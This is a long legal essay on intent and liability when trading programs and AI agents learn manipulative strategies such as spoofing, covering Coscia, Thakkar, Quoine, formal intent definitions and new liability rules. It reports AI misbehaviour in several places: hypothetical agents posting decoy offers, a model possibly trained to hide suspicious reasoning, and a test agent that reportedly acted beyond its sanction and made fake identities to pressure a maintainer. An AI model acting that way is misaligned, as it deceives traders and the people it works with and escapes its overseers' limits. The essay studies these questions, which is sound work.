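Nobody has yet settled which explanation is right. SEBI barred Jane Street from trading and lifted the ban after the firm deposited the disputed sum in escrow. Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, reports the firm's argument that earlier inquiries by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had cleared it. Jane Street also wants order logs that identify the other side of its trades. SEBI considers those identities irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. Business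 Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) reports SEBI's view that the firm has enough material and should explain its conduct.

Jane Street doesn't need anyone else's records to explain why it traded, but it may need them to show that the index would have risen anyway. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the records.

### When nobody wrote the cancellation rule

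Suppose investigators find that the corn program from the previous section, which learned its strategy by itself, cancelled its orders at the same two rates as Coscia. Nobody asked the program to place decoy orders, and no line of its code withdraws an order after a partial fill.

Statistics are much weaker evidence of a person's intent when a program learned its strategy in training. Bessembinder's test could still rule out chance, because a program that has learned to build up large offers before cancelling them will do so repeatedly. But the test would show only that there was a strategy, not that anyone at the firm chose it. Unless the program's own aims can count as intent, investigators have to look at what people did before and after the training.

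Investigators would probably start with the reward used to train the program. A reward for profit is weak evidence of intent, since every trading firm wants profit. Stronger evidence would be an engineer's decision to subtract $500 from the reward whenever a large order traded. That would teach the program to do roughly what Coscia's partial-fill rule did, without anyone writing the rule. The engineer might say the penalty was meant to prevent dangerously large positions. Investigators could then ask why the firm did not forbid large orders instead.

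Test results can show what the firm knew before it switched the program on, and whether someone chose the program's behaviour. A firm might train ten versions and find that nine make modest profits, while the tenth makes far more and almost never fills a large order. If someone reads those results and picks the tenth, that person has selected the behaviour even though nobody designed it, which comes fairly close to commissioning it. The choice is much weaker evidence of intent if the person saw only the profit figures.

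Once the program is trading, alerts and the responses to them matter more as evidence of intent. From September 2013, 3Red's compliance officer, Gregory O'Connor, received alerts about orders that were large compared with the other side of the order book. From January 2015, he also received a daily report of cancelled orders followed within ten milliseconds by an opposite order. He reviewed the alerts and made notes. In another firm's case, notes like these could show that somebody investigated honestly, or saw the pattern every day and did nothing.

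Internal messages can be just as ambiguous. In January 2014 O'Connor wrote that he had no immediate objection to a strategy Oystacher had proposed, because its orders would be small and hidden, "limiting impact". That suggests concern for other traders, but also that people at 3Red understood what large, visible orders could do to a market.

### From day 10 to day 11

A firm's position can change overnight while its program stays the same. Here is an invented timeline for the corn program.

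| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 (day 1) | The firm switches on the program after ordinary tests |
| 1 to 9 June | The program posts and withdraws 280 offers of 200 contracts each. None trades, and nobody notices |
| 10 June (day 10), 4 p.m. | A compliance officer spots the pattern and emails the head of trading. The email warns that this looks like spoofing and that 90% of the profit comes from purchases made while the offers are in the book |
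| 11 June (day 11), 8 a.m. | The head of trading reads the email and lets the program start unchanged |
| 11 June, by noon | The program posts and withdraws another 20 offers |

The email does not make the first 280 offers spoofing, because nobody at the firm intended anything by them when the program placed them. The firm may have been careless not to check sooner, which is a less serious accusation.

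The 20 offers on 11 June are different, because the head of trading knew what the program would do. Letting it run was at least reckless, which is enough for Rule 180.1 as the CFTC reads it, but even knowledge may not be enough for spoofing. A prosecutor could use the 90% figure to argue intent. The head of trading could not dismiss the offers as a useless side effect, because the profit depended on them. Someone who keeps a program running for its profit, and knows that the profit comes from misleading offers, arguably intends the offers and their withdrawal as the means of making it.

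A court might not accept this argument because, unlike Coscia, the head of trading never asked for the behaviour. But Coscia didn't place his orders one by one either. He let a program run knowing how it would handle his orders, and by the morning of 11 June the head of trading was doing the same.

The content of the warning matters a great deal. If the email had mentioned only that the program cancels 98% of its orders, the head of trading would have learned almost nothing, because that rate is normal for a fast trader. The warning would have been evidence in the firm's favour if the head of trading had paused the program at five past eight or capped its offers at a few contracts.

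A person's intent is harder to establish when the program keeps learning. Suppose the firm does cap the offers, and on 24 June the program learns a different tactic, such as heavy buying just before the close. The email of 10 June was about withdrawn offers, so it does not prove that anyone knew about the new pattern, but it weakens any claim by the head of trading that there was no reason to keep watching.

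## Whether a program's own aims can count as intent

Nobody at the corn firm intended the 280 large offers that its program posted and withdrew before 10 June. But if a person had done the same, a jury would probably call it intentional.

People disagree about whether a program can have intent. Some lawyers think programs have no intentions, and that courts should judge how carefully people build and use them. Some computer scientists think they can define intent precisely enough to test for it in software. In a case about two trading programs, the Singapore Court of Appeal looked only at what a human programmer knew.

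### Judging the people by objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that, where a rule requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose in a human, courts instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

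Ayres and Balkin's main argument is about why the law takes a person's state of mind into account. An American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, because otherwise people would be afraid to say true things. A program has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

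That is a good argument about programs, but a firm that runs a market-making program can be frightened. Their two examples, defamation and copyright, also involve harms that people can usually recognise without knowing anyone's motive, whereas motive separates spoofing from ordinary trading. Any legitimate market-making program will foreseeably cancel most of its orders, so a court that presumed it intended to cancel them would treat every market maker as a spoofer.

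The second proposal works better here. The corn firm's liability would depend on whether its ordinary tests were good enough, given the published experiments in which programs learned to spoof. A 2023 US Senate bill, which Ayres and Balkin cite, would have taken a similar approach to securities law, dropping the state-of-mind requirement for violations involving AI unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

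### A definition that applies to programs

Under the simplest formal definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not caused that outcome. By this definition, the corn program intended the fall in price if it would have withheld its offers had they not lowered the price.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from this idea but shows that it is "not quite right". It fails when an agent has two reasons to act, either of which would be enough. Suppose posting the offers costs a program $10 in fees and risk. The offers earn it $50 in the corn market and another $50 in the wheat market, where prices follow corn. If the offers stopped affecting corn, the program would still post them for the gain in wheat, and vice versa. The simple definition therefore implies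 that the program intended neither effect.

Their solution is to imagine that the agent gets the outcome for free. Let a be the action the agent took, a′ an alternative, and O a set of outcomes. The agent intended to affect O if, for some alternative,

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)

and if this is not true for any smaller part of O. EU is expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent. In the example, posting the offers is worth 50 + 50 − 10 = $90. If the corn price fell anyway, doing nothing would be worth $50, which is still less. If both prices fell anyway, doing nothing would be worth $100, and the program would have no reason left to post. So it intended both falls.

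When results are uncertain, a further condition counts only the best outcome the agent thought possible as intended, so a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend the death. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a flaw in this condition. An app that earns most when its user falls asleep with a video playing would "intend" the user to fall asleep, even if it had no influence over that. In their version, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

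### Changing the market around the corn program

Ward and colleagues also turn the definition into an experiment. Researchers guarantee an outcome and treat any change in the agent's behaviour as evidence that it intended that outcome. They don't need to know the agent's goals or read its code. For the corn program, investigators would need a preserved copy and a simulated market. They might expect the following results from a program whose offers are decoys and from one that aims to sell.

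| Change to the simulated market | Program using decoys | Program that wants to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Other traders no longer lower their prices when they see a large offer | Stops posting offers | Keeps posting them |
| The price dips at the same times without any offer | Stops posting offers | Keeps posting them, perhaps at other prices |
| A buyer approaches the offer | Withdraws it | Lets it trade |

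The first change must stop the simulated traders from treating large offers as a signal while still letting them trade against those offers. If they ignored large offers completely, they would not buy from them, and the honest seller would give up too.

The first two changes show whether the corn program made the offers in order to lower the price. The third is there because the American ban on spoofing also requires an intent to cancel. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) connects the two intents by treating every step necessary to reach an intended result as intended too. Withdrawing the offer is arguably such a step, because a filled offer would leave the program with a large unwanted position.

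The result can also depend on whether the copy is still learning. The Q-learning program worked through by hand earlier learned to post a misleading bid before selling. The bid had a value of 54 in its table, and an immediate sale had a value of 10. Suppose the other traders now ignore the bid, so that selling after it also brings only $10. A copy that keeps learning posts the bid nine more times before the bid's value drops below 10, and then it stops. A frozen copy keeps posting the bid forever because its table never changes.

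Taken literally, the experiment would show that the frozen copy never intended to raise the price. That seems wrong, because all of the bid's value came from the price rise. Retraining gives better evidence of why the program came to post the bid, but it partly tests the training method and not only the copy that traded that day.

Investigators can't infer a program's aim from its reward alone either. Ward and colleagues discuss a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and kept running to the right. By their definition, it had never intended to get the coin. A trading program rewarded for profit might likewise have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied profit in training.

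### Foreseen side effects

Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would not start the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

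Criminal law is often stricter. English courts can treat a virtually certain side effect as intended, which lawyers call oblique intent. Ashton discusses someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money without wishing to kill the passengers. An unreliable bomb is no excuse, because the test is whether the deaths are virtually certain if the plan succeeds. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds this idea to the kind of definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use.

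Oblique intent makes sense for killing, which is wrong whether or not the killer wanted the death. It fits markets badly, because a pension fund that sells a huge number of shares knows the price will fall, even if it doesn't want that. Ashton's definition of direct intent has a similar problem, because it lets an observer infer an aim whenever the agent had an alternative that was less likely to cause the result. The pension fund could have kept its shares, so it would count as aiming for the lower price. For market manipulation, the narrower definition that excuses Bob is probably better, even though it also excuses some callous behaviour.

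Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the narrower definition can still give different answers depending on how someone describes the situation. An expert for the corn firm could treat "other programs lower their bids" and "other traders are misled" as separate effects of an offer, only the first of which makes money. Misleading traders would then be a side effect. A prosecution expert could treat them as a single effect, and the program would have intended it. The mathematics doesn't determine which description is right, so a court would have to choose.

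### What the programmer knew

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal avoided these difficulties by leaving the program's aims out of its analysis. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. According to Ashton, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from all orders except B2C2's. Its software then treated B2C2's price as the market price, classed some customers who had borrowed to trade as unable to cover their debts, and closed their positions by trading with B2C2 at about 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price nine months earlier so that the program could run safely without market data.

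Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. The court reasoned that both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that Quoine had to show that the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept the price, and had acted to exploit this, but Quoine failed to do so.

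The court considered the programmer's knowledge at any time up to the contract. *Algorithmic Contracts*, a legal commentary, adds that the doctrine applies if the programmer or user learns of a likely mistake later and leaves the program running to exploit it. If a court applied this reasoning to the corn firm, the first 280 offers would be innocent and the 20 on 11 June would not. The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have given more weight to what was obvious to a reasonable person, which is closer to Ayres and Balkin's view.

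*Quoine* is a contract case, so it is not binding in a manipulation case. Its reasoning also doesn't transfer easily to programs that learn. The programmer's knowledge was informative in *Quoine* because a person had chosen the price. Once training stops, the corn program could be just as deterministic as B2C2's, but its programmers would still not know what it would do. Ashton cites a suggestion that courts could treat a learning program as an agent acting for its programmer.

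### Opaque models

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that some machine-learning models are too opaque for the law's usual tests to work. The problem is especially bad for what he calls "basis" intent, where the offence depends on the reason for an act. Ashton gives spoofing as an example. For most crimes, a prosecutor can show that something forbidden happened before asking who intended it, but when a program places and cancels an order, it may be unclear whether there was an offence at all.

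One reply is that human minds are opaque too. An English judge once told a jury that it could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, and would have to judge by what he did and said. Investigators can do more with a program, because they can copy it, change one thing and run it again. They can also test causation by training one version that can post waiting orders and another that can't. Comparing the two shows what difference that design decision made, even if nobody can interpret either model.

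Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. On that view, nobody has to prove that the system has a mind.

These replies work against the claim that nobody can find a purpose in an opaque model. They work much less well against the concern that the people who built the model may have been unable to predict what it would do, because discovering the program's purpose afterwards doesn't change what they knew at the time.

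### A language model's written reasoning

A language-model agent may write out its reasoning before it acts. If a trading agent writes that it will push the price down with large offers and then withdraw them, that looks like an admission of intent.

Ward and colleagues found a case where a model's written reasoning matched its behaviour. They instructed GPT-4, a 2023 language model, to get a user to say "banana", and told it that the user would first have to say "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed "monkey" first, steered the conversation towards that word, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. This is an easy case, however, because the researchers had given the model its goal and asked it to write down its reasoning.

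Another of their examples is more worrying for investigators. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Naming the explosive may have alerted the model to what the text was, or made it more cautious. This is more likely than the explanation the experiment seems to imply, which is that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives and stopped because the user already knew how. In the same way, if investigators tell a trading model that other traders ignore large orders, it could behave better just because the prompt mentions this. They should change the simulated market without describing the change in the prompt.

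An agent's written reasoning is probably most useful as a source of testable predictions. If the agent writes that it is posting offers to reduce a large holding, investigators can rerun the episode with no holding to reduce. If the agent still posts the same offers, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. Innocent-sounding reasoning deserves less weight than incriminating reasoning, because a developer may have trained the model not to write anything suspicious, and that training may not have changed how it behaves.

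A trader's messages to a model are much better evidence of the trader's purpose than the model's reasoning is. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) allowed prosecutors to read roughly 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, because legal privilege did not protect them. The ruling does not decide anything about manipulation by AI or a program's intent, but it suggests that prosecutors will often be able to see what a trader asked a model to do.

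### Fake accounts in a security test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the model created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

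The fake accounts clearly served a purpose, because there would have been no reason to create them if the maintainer had approved the code at once. It is harder to establish what the model understood, and the technical report calls it "uncertain" how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

In October AISI published a follow-up study of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. An investigator in a similar case might simply ask the model, separately from the task, whether such an attack would be harmful, and get the answer yes.

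Suppose a brokerage asks its trading agent whether spoofing is wrong, and the agent says it is. That answer would be strong evidence of knowledge if a human defendant gave it, but it is weaker evidence from a model, because a model that answers a direct question correctly may not use that information while pursuing a task. The brokerage might therefore have learned very little about how the agent would trade.

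### A purpose but no defendant

Suppose the experiments show that the corn program posts offers to push the price down, stops when they no longer work, and withdraws them whenever a buyer comes close to accepting them. An investigator could reasonably conclude that the program's purpose was to mislead other traders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to become increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if a human performed them. The corn program has arguably taken such an action, but it isn't human and cannot at present commit a crime.

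The program's purpose also doesn't automatically become anyone else's. Ashton explains why the obvious ways of attributing it to a person fail. Someone who deliberately uses a program to commit a crime is guilty, as with any other tool, but nobody at the corn firm was doing so before 10 June. Someone who encourages another's crime can be liable as an accessory, but only if the other party commits a crime, which the program can't do.

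Making the program a legal person would not help much. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that legal systems have treated corporations, Hindu idols and rivers as persons, but always with human officeholders whom the authorities could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have nobody in that position. If the corn program were the only defendant, there would be no money to pay a fine and nobody to imprison.

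The experiments could still matter as evidence about people. The firm could have run them before switching the program on, and a firm that suspected what they would show and chose not to run them might be accused of wilful blindness, which courts sometimes treat as knowledge. Legislators could go further and attribute the program's purpose to a person or company, as they already attribute some employees' acts to their employers. No definition of intent can settle whether that should be the designer who chose the reward, the deployer who connected the program to the exchange or the user whose money it traded, so legislators would have to decide that separately.

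## When the designer is liable

In 2018 US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, a Chicago programmer, with helping a customer to spoof. The customer was Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom US authorities had linked to the flash crash. Thakkar had placed none of the orders himself. Only traders had faced a spoofing-based charge before, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's account of the trial, *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019).

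### The back-of-the-book function

Sarao emailed Thakkar in October 2011 to ask for a custom trading program. Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, had up to four developers. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) describes the feature at issue, a "back of the book" option that kept a large order at the end of the queue at its price.

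An order went to the back of the queue if the trader increased its size, but not if the trader reduced it. So when other traders joined the queue behind Sarao's order for 300 contracts, his program cut the order to 299 and then raised it back to 300. If somebody traded against even one contract anyway, the program cancelled the rest at once.

Thakkar argued in his defence that the program had legitimate uses, such as imitating "fill and kill" orders on exchanges that did not offer them. Such an order trades whatever it can immediately and cancels the rest, which resembles the cancellation rule, but it doesn't wait in the book for others to see. Traders who want to trade also usually compete for a place at the front of the queue, so it is hard to see why an honest one would pay for software that gives that place up. Together, the two features look like a way to display an order without trading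 it.

The complaint quotes other hints. Sarao wanted the program to ignore small new orders, because constant changes of one contract had "started to look a little strange". In the agreement he drew up in January 2012, Thakkar noted that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit", meaning he did not want anyone to trade against these orders. Thakkar first offered to do the work for $12,500, roughly at or below cost, because he hoped to sell the program to other traders too. The final fee was $24,200, and Edge kept the right to resell the code. People who think they are helping with a crime don't usually plan to market the tool openly, so the resale plan may count slightly in Thakkar's favour.

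Edge began work 17 months after the flash crash, but some accounts wrongly connect this software with the crash. In a Bloomberg Law column, two defence lawyers treat the crash as the spoofing at issue in Thakkar's case. Wired's *When Coding is Criminal* (2019) attributes the software that Sarao used in 2010 to another developer, which fits the dates better, but it also states as fact that his spoofing sparked the crash.

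### The trial and the civil settlement

Sarao testified for the prosecution under his plea deal. He said he was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the program was for. But he admitted that the two had never agreed to spoof, that he did not think they were colluding, and that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders. Conspiracy requires an agreement, so on 4 April 2019 Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of that charge. Two counts of aiding and abetting remained, which depended mainly on what Thakkar knew.

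Thakkar said he had simply passed Sarao's specifications to his employees, none of whom knew of any criminal purpose. His lawyer compared him to a phone salesman whose customer later uses the phone in a drug deal. The comparison fits Thakkar less well than it would fit the seller of an off-the-shelf program, because he built this one to Sarao's specifications and discussed them with Sarao for months. From March 2012, while Edge was still modifying the program, Thakkar also sat on a CFTC advisory subcommittee whose working group discussed spoofing.

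Prosecutors had wanted the judge to give the jury an "ostrich" instruction, which would have let jurors treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. The judge excluded it, and FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of spoofing manages to get rid of controversial “ostrich” instruction* describes the government's proposal as untimely. The trial therefore did not test how a jury would treat a developer who suspected the truth and chose not to ask.

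The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial on 9 April. Ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favoured acquittal, according to Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019). Two weeks later the Department of Justice asked the judge to dismiss the remaining charges, and he did.

The CFTC had also brought a civil case against Thakkar and Edge, and it continued after the criminal case ended. In August 2020, the agency agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar permanently (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). Edge settled. The *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2020) required Edge to give up the $24,200 fee and pay a $48,400 penalty, and banned it for two years from programming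 for anyone who trades on the markets the CFTC regulates.

The order includes a finding that Edge knew Sarao planned to spoof, but Edge agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, and no judge or jury weighed the evidence. James McDonald, the CFTC's enforcement director, presented the result in the agency's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) as establishing that companies can be liable for this kind of help. The settlement is weak support for that claim, because it shows only that the CFTC is willing to sue and that one small company chose to pay $72,600 rather than go to trial.

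### Why Coscia's programmer faced no charge

Prosecutors called Jeremiah Park, Michael Coscia's programmer, as a witness instead of charging him. Perkins Coie reports that the prosecutors in Thakkar's case said the difference was that Park did not know Coscia intended any wrongdoing.

That distinction is not obvious. Park had heard Coscia's request for a decoy and, as Ripple recounts, testified that he designed the large orders specifically to avoid being filled. Both his program and Thakkar's cancelled partly filled orders. Park seems to have had at least as much reason for suspicion as Thakkar. Perhaps prosecutors needed his testimony more than they needed another defendant, or believed him when he said what he had understood. Either way, a programmer can't learn much about where the legal line is by comparing who was charged.

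### What makes a designer an accomplice

The Supreme Court has since restated the test for aiding and abetting in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, arguing that they helped dealers make illegal sales to traffickers. Kagan (2025) wrote for a unanimous court that an accomplice must take an active step to further the crime and must intend to make it easier to commit. She quoted Judge Learned Hand's older formula, under which an accomplice takes part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

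So the designer must have helped, known about the wrong, and aimed to bring it about. Knowledge is part of the test because nobody can aim to assist a crime they know nothing about. But knowledge alone is not enough. Kagan explained that an ordinary merchant does not become liable just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

She contrasted two earlier cases. In the first, a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as a typical physician bought. The pharmacy also offered him special discounts and carried on after official warnings, and the court held that it could be convicted. In the second, ISIS used social media platforms to recruit and raise money. The companies allegedly knew and did too little to stop it, but they were not liable because they had given ISIS no special help.

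Kagan was interpreting the general criminal statute. The CFTC relies on a separate provision covering anyone who "willfully" aids a violation. A court would probably read that provision similarly, though it isn't bound to.

A custom tool like Edge's is the easiest case for a prosecutor because the help is active and goes to one identifiable trader. A contractor who knows what a feature is for, and works to make it perform well, is trying to make the scheme succeed in the ordinary sense. That holds even if he is paid a flat fee, as Thakkar was, which might suggest he didn't care whether the spoofing made money. The prosecutor then mainly has to prove knowledge, and the criminal case against Thakkar failed on that point.

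The same reasoning applies if the tool learns. A contractor who trains an agent to avoid fills on large orders at the customer's request should not escape liability just because the finished program contains no explicit instruction to cancel them.

A company that sells the same trading bot to 5,000 subscribers, and suspects that about 50 of them use it to spoof, is much closer to Kagan's ordinary merchant. A prosecutor would struggle to show that the company wanted those 50 to succeed. That could change if one subscriber asked the support desk how to keep decoy orders from trading and an engineer changed the settings to do it, because the company would then have given specific help with a particular scheme.

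A laboratory that trains a general-purpose model and never hears of the trade is not an accomplice, because it neither knows of the wrong nor intends it. The case is harder if the laboratory's monitoring flags a customer who is using the model to spoof, and nobody acts. Kagan's account of the social media case suggests that merely failing to stop a customer would rarely be enough to make the laboratory an accomplice. If its staff read the alert and then helped the customer improve the strategy, their conduct would look more like the pharmacy's.

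A designer can be liable as an accomplice only if somebody else committed an offence. Before 10 June, nobody at the corn firm had the intent that the spoofing ban requires, so there was no spoofing for a designer to aid. Accomplice liability therefore does not cover manipulation that emerges without a manipulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission needs less proof of an accomplice's state of mind, since recklessly giving substantial help with a violation involving shares is enough, but it too must first show that another person broke the law.

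Regulators still bring aiding-and-abetting claims against people who write software. Baker Botts' *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit and Aiding-and-Abetting Claims* (2026) describes the end of the CFTC's case against Nishad Singh, who was head of engineering at the failed crypto exchange FTX, not a trader. The case concerned fraud at the exchange, not an agent's unexpected behaviour.

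### Suing a designer for carelessness

In a civil claim for negligence, the injured person has to show that the designer owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. They do not have to show that the designer acted with intent or that another person committed a crime.

Judge Hand also suggested a well-known way to decide whether someone was careless. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

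B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company is about to sell an agent for trading corn. Testing it for decoy orders would cost $40,000. Without the test there is a 5% chance that the agent will cost other traders $2 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000, so the company should pay for the test. The designer of a trading agent can hardly call the danger unimaginable now that researchers have published experiments in which agents learned to spoof.

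Product liability focuses more on the product than on the maker's conduct. In much of the United States, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. Byrd's experiment could help a plaintiff, because steering the agent away from suspicious sequences removed most of the behaviour that resembled spoofing. The designer might object that the method can miss unfamiliar styles of spoofing. Steering also cut profits, but that is a weaker objection to the extent that the lost profit came from misleading people.

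A designer can also be liable for failing to warn. If the designer's tests showed the agent posting offers that never traded, the buyer needed to know that before connecting the agent to an exchange. But the buyer would learn very little from a general sentence in the manual about "unexpected strategies", and the farmer on the other side of the trade would never read it.

The usual obstacle to these claims is that the victims have lost only money. Traders testified about their losses at Coscia's trial. One firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, another lost $10,000 in an hour, and a third probably lost a few hundred thousand dollars. Lawyers call such losses, which involve no injury or property damage, pure economic loss, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation for it in negligence or product liability.

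The reluctance has a sensible basis. A car with bad brakes injures the people it hits, but a false offer can affect everyone who trades at the distorted price and everyone who relied on that price in other contracts. A small mistake could make a programmer liable to thousands of strangers for an amount nobody could estimate in advance. Courts also reason that a business can protect itself against financial loss by contract. That reasoning works for the firm that buys an agent, since it can negotiate a warranty, but not for a farmer who trades anonymously and doesn't know whose software is on the other side.

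The Commodity Exchange Act lets some injured traders sue manipulators and those who wilfully help them. To succeed against a helper, a trader must prove both a violation and the helper's state of mind, so a trader harmed by a designer who was merely careless may have no claim against that designer.

### New rules in Europe and California

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) updates product liability law and expressly treats software as a product. A person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Many summaries get this date slightly wrong because the original text said "after 9 December 2026", which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed to "after 8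 December 2026".

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will do little for victims of market manipulation. It compensates individuals, not companies, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and its recitals say that pure economic loss does not on its own give rise to liability. A customer might have a claim if a defective trading agent deleted their family photographs, but another trader who lost their savings because the agent distorted a price would not.

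A companion proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped more. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. Because it relied on each country's existing fault law, a trader might have benefited in a country such as France, which compensates financial loss more readily than Germany does. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that legislators were unlikely to agree on it.

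California has taken a narrower step. Since January 2026, under AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) describes the law as a guardrail to ensure accountability.

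The law removes a defence but doesn't create a new claim. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the case, including a kind of loss that the law compensates. The defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was more at fault. The designer of the corn agent could not escape responsibility by arguing that the agent taught itself the behaviour, but could argue that nobody could have predicted that it would. A jury may see little difference between the two arguments.

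The difference matters most for specialised agents. A company that rewards an agent only for trading profit will find it hard to call spoofing unforeseeable. The maker of a general-purpose model can argue this more easily, since it may not have known that anyone would use the model to trade corn.

### Registering the people who design algorithms

Another approach is to identify the responsible designer before anything goes wrong. Since 2017 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, has required certain people at its member firms to register as securities traders and pass an exam. The rule applies to those primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares and some related securities, and to those who supervise that work day to day. Not every programmer on the team has to register.

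Registration makes it harder for a firm to claim that the programmers knew nothing about trading rules and the traders knew nothing about the code. It also puts the designer's career in the industry at stake. However, it would not have covered Thakkar, an outside contractor working on futures software, and it does not cover engineers at an AI laboratory that only supplies a model to a brokerage.

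Learning agents also make it harder to say what counts as a significant modification. An engineer might get a completely different strategy by changing one number in the reward and retraining the agent, yet rewrite 10,000 lines of code without changing any trades. A sensible regulator would judge a modification by its effect on the agent's trading, though a firm can only know that effect if it measures it.

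### Deterrence and ordinary software work

The case for pursuing designers is that one developer can equip many manipulators. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Individuals Charged With Deceptive Trading Practices Executed on U.S. Commodities Markets*, which announced the charges against Thakkar, McDonald promised to go after people "who build the tools designed to spoof". Sarao apparently could not build the tool in Thakkar's case himself, and he made over $1 million from spoofed trades with it.

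Edge's financial penalty would be a weak deterrent by itself. The company gave up its fee and paid twice that amount on top, or three times the fee in total. If F is the fee and p is the chance of getting caught, a developer who ignored every other cost would expect to gain

F − p × 3F

which is positive whenever p is below one in three. The real deterrents were the two-year ban and, for Thakkar, more than a year under criminal charges. Those fall on the innocent as well, since a defendant pays for a lawyer and loses customers long before a jury reaches a view.

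That is why the fear that liability would discourage ordinary programming work deserves to be taken seriously. The defence lawyer Stephen Obie warned in Wired that prosecutors might pursue programmers for deliberately avoiding the truth about a customer's plans. He also cited the concern of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that a securities ruling against the creator of a crypto trading platform could be read as covering people who merely write and publish code. Almost any tool for placing and cancelling orders quickly can help a spoofer. If developers had to answer for every foreseeable misuse, the cautious ones would stop selling to small traders they could not afford to investigate, while large firms with their own engineers would be little affected.

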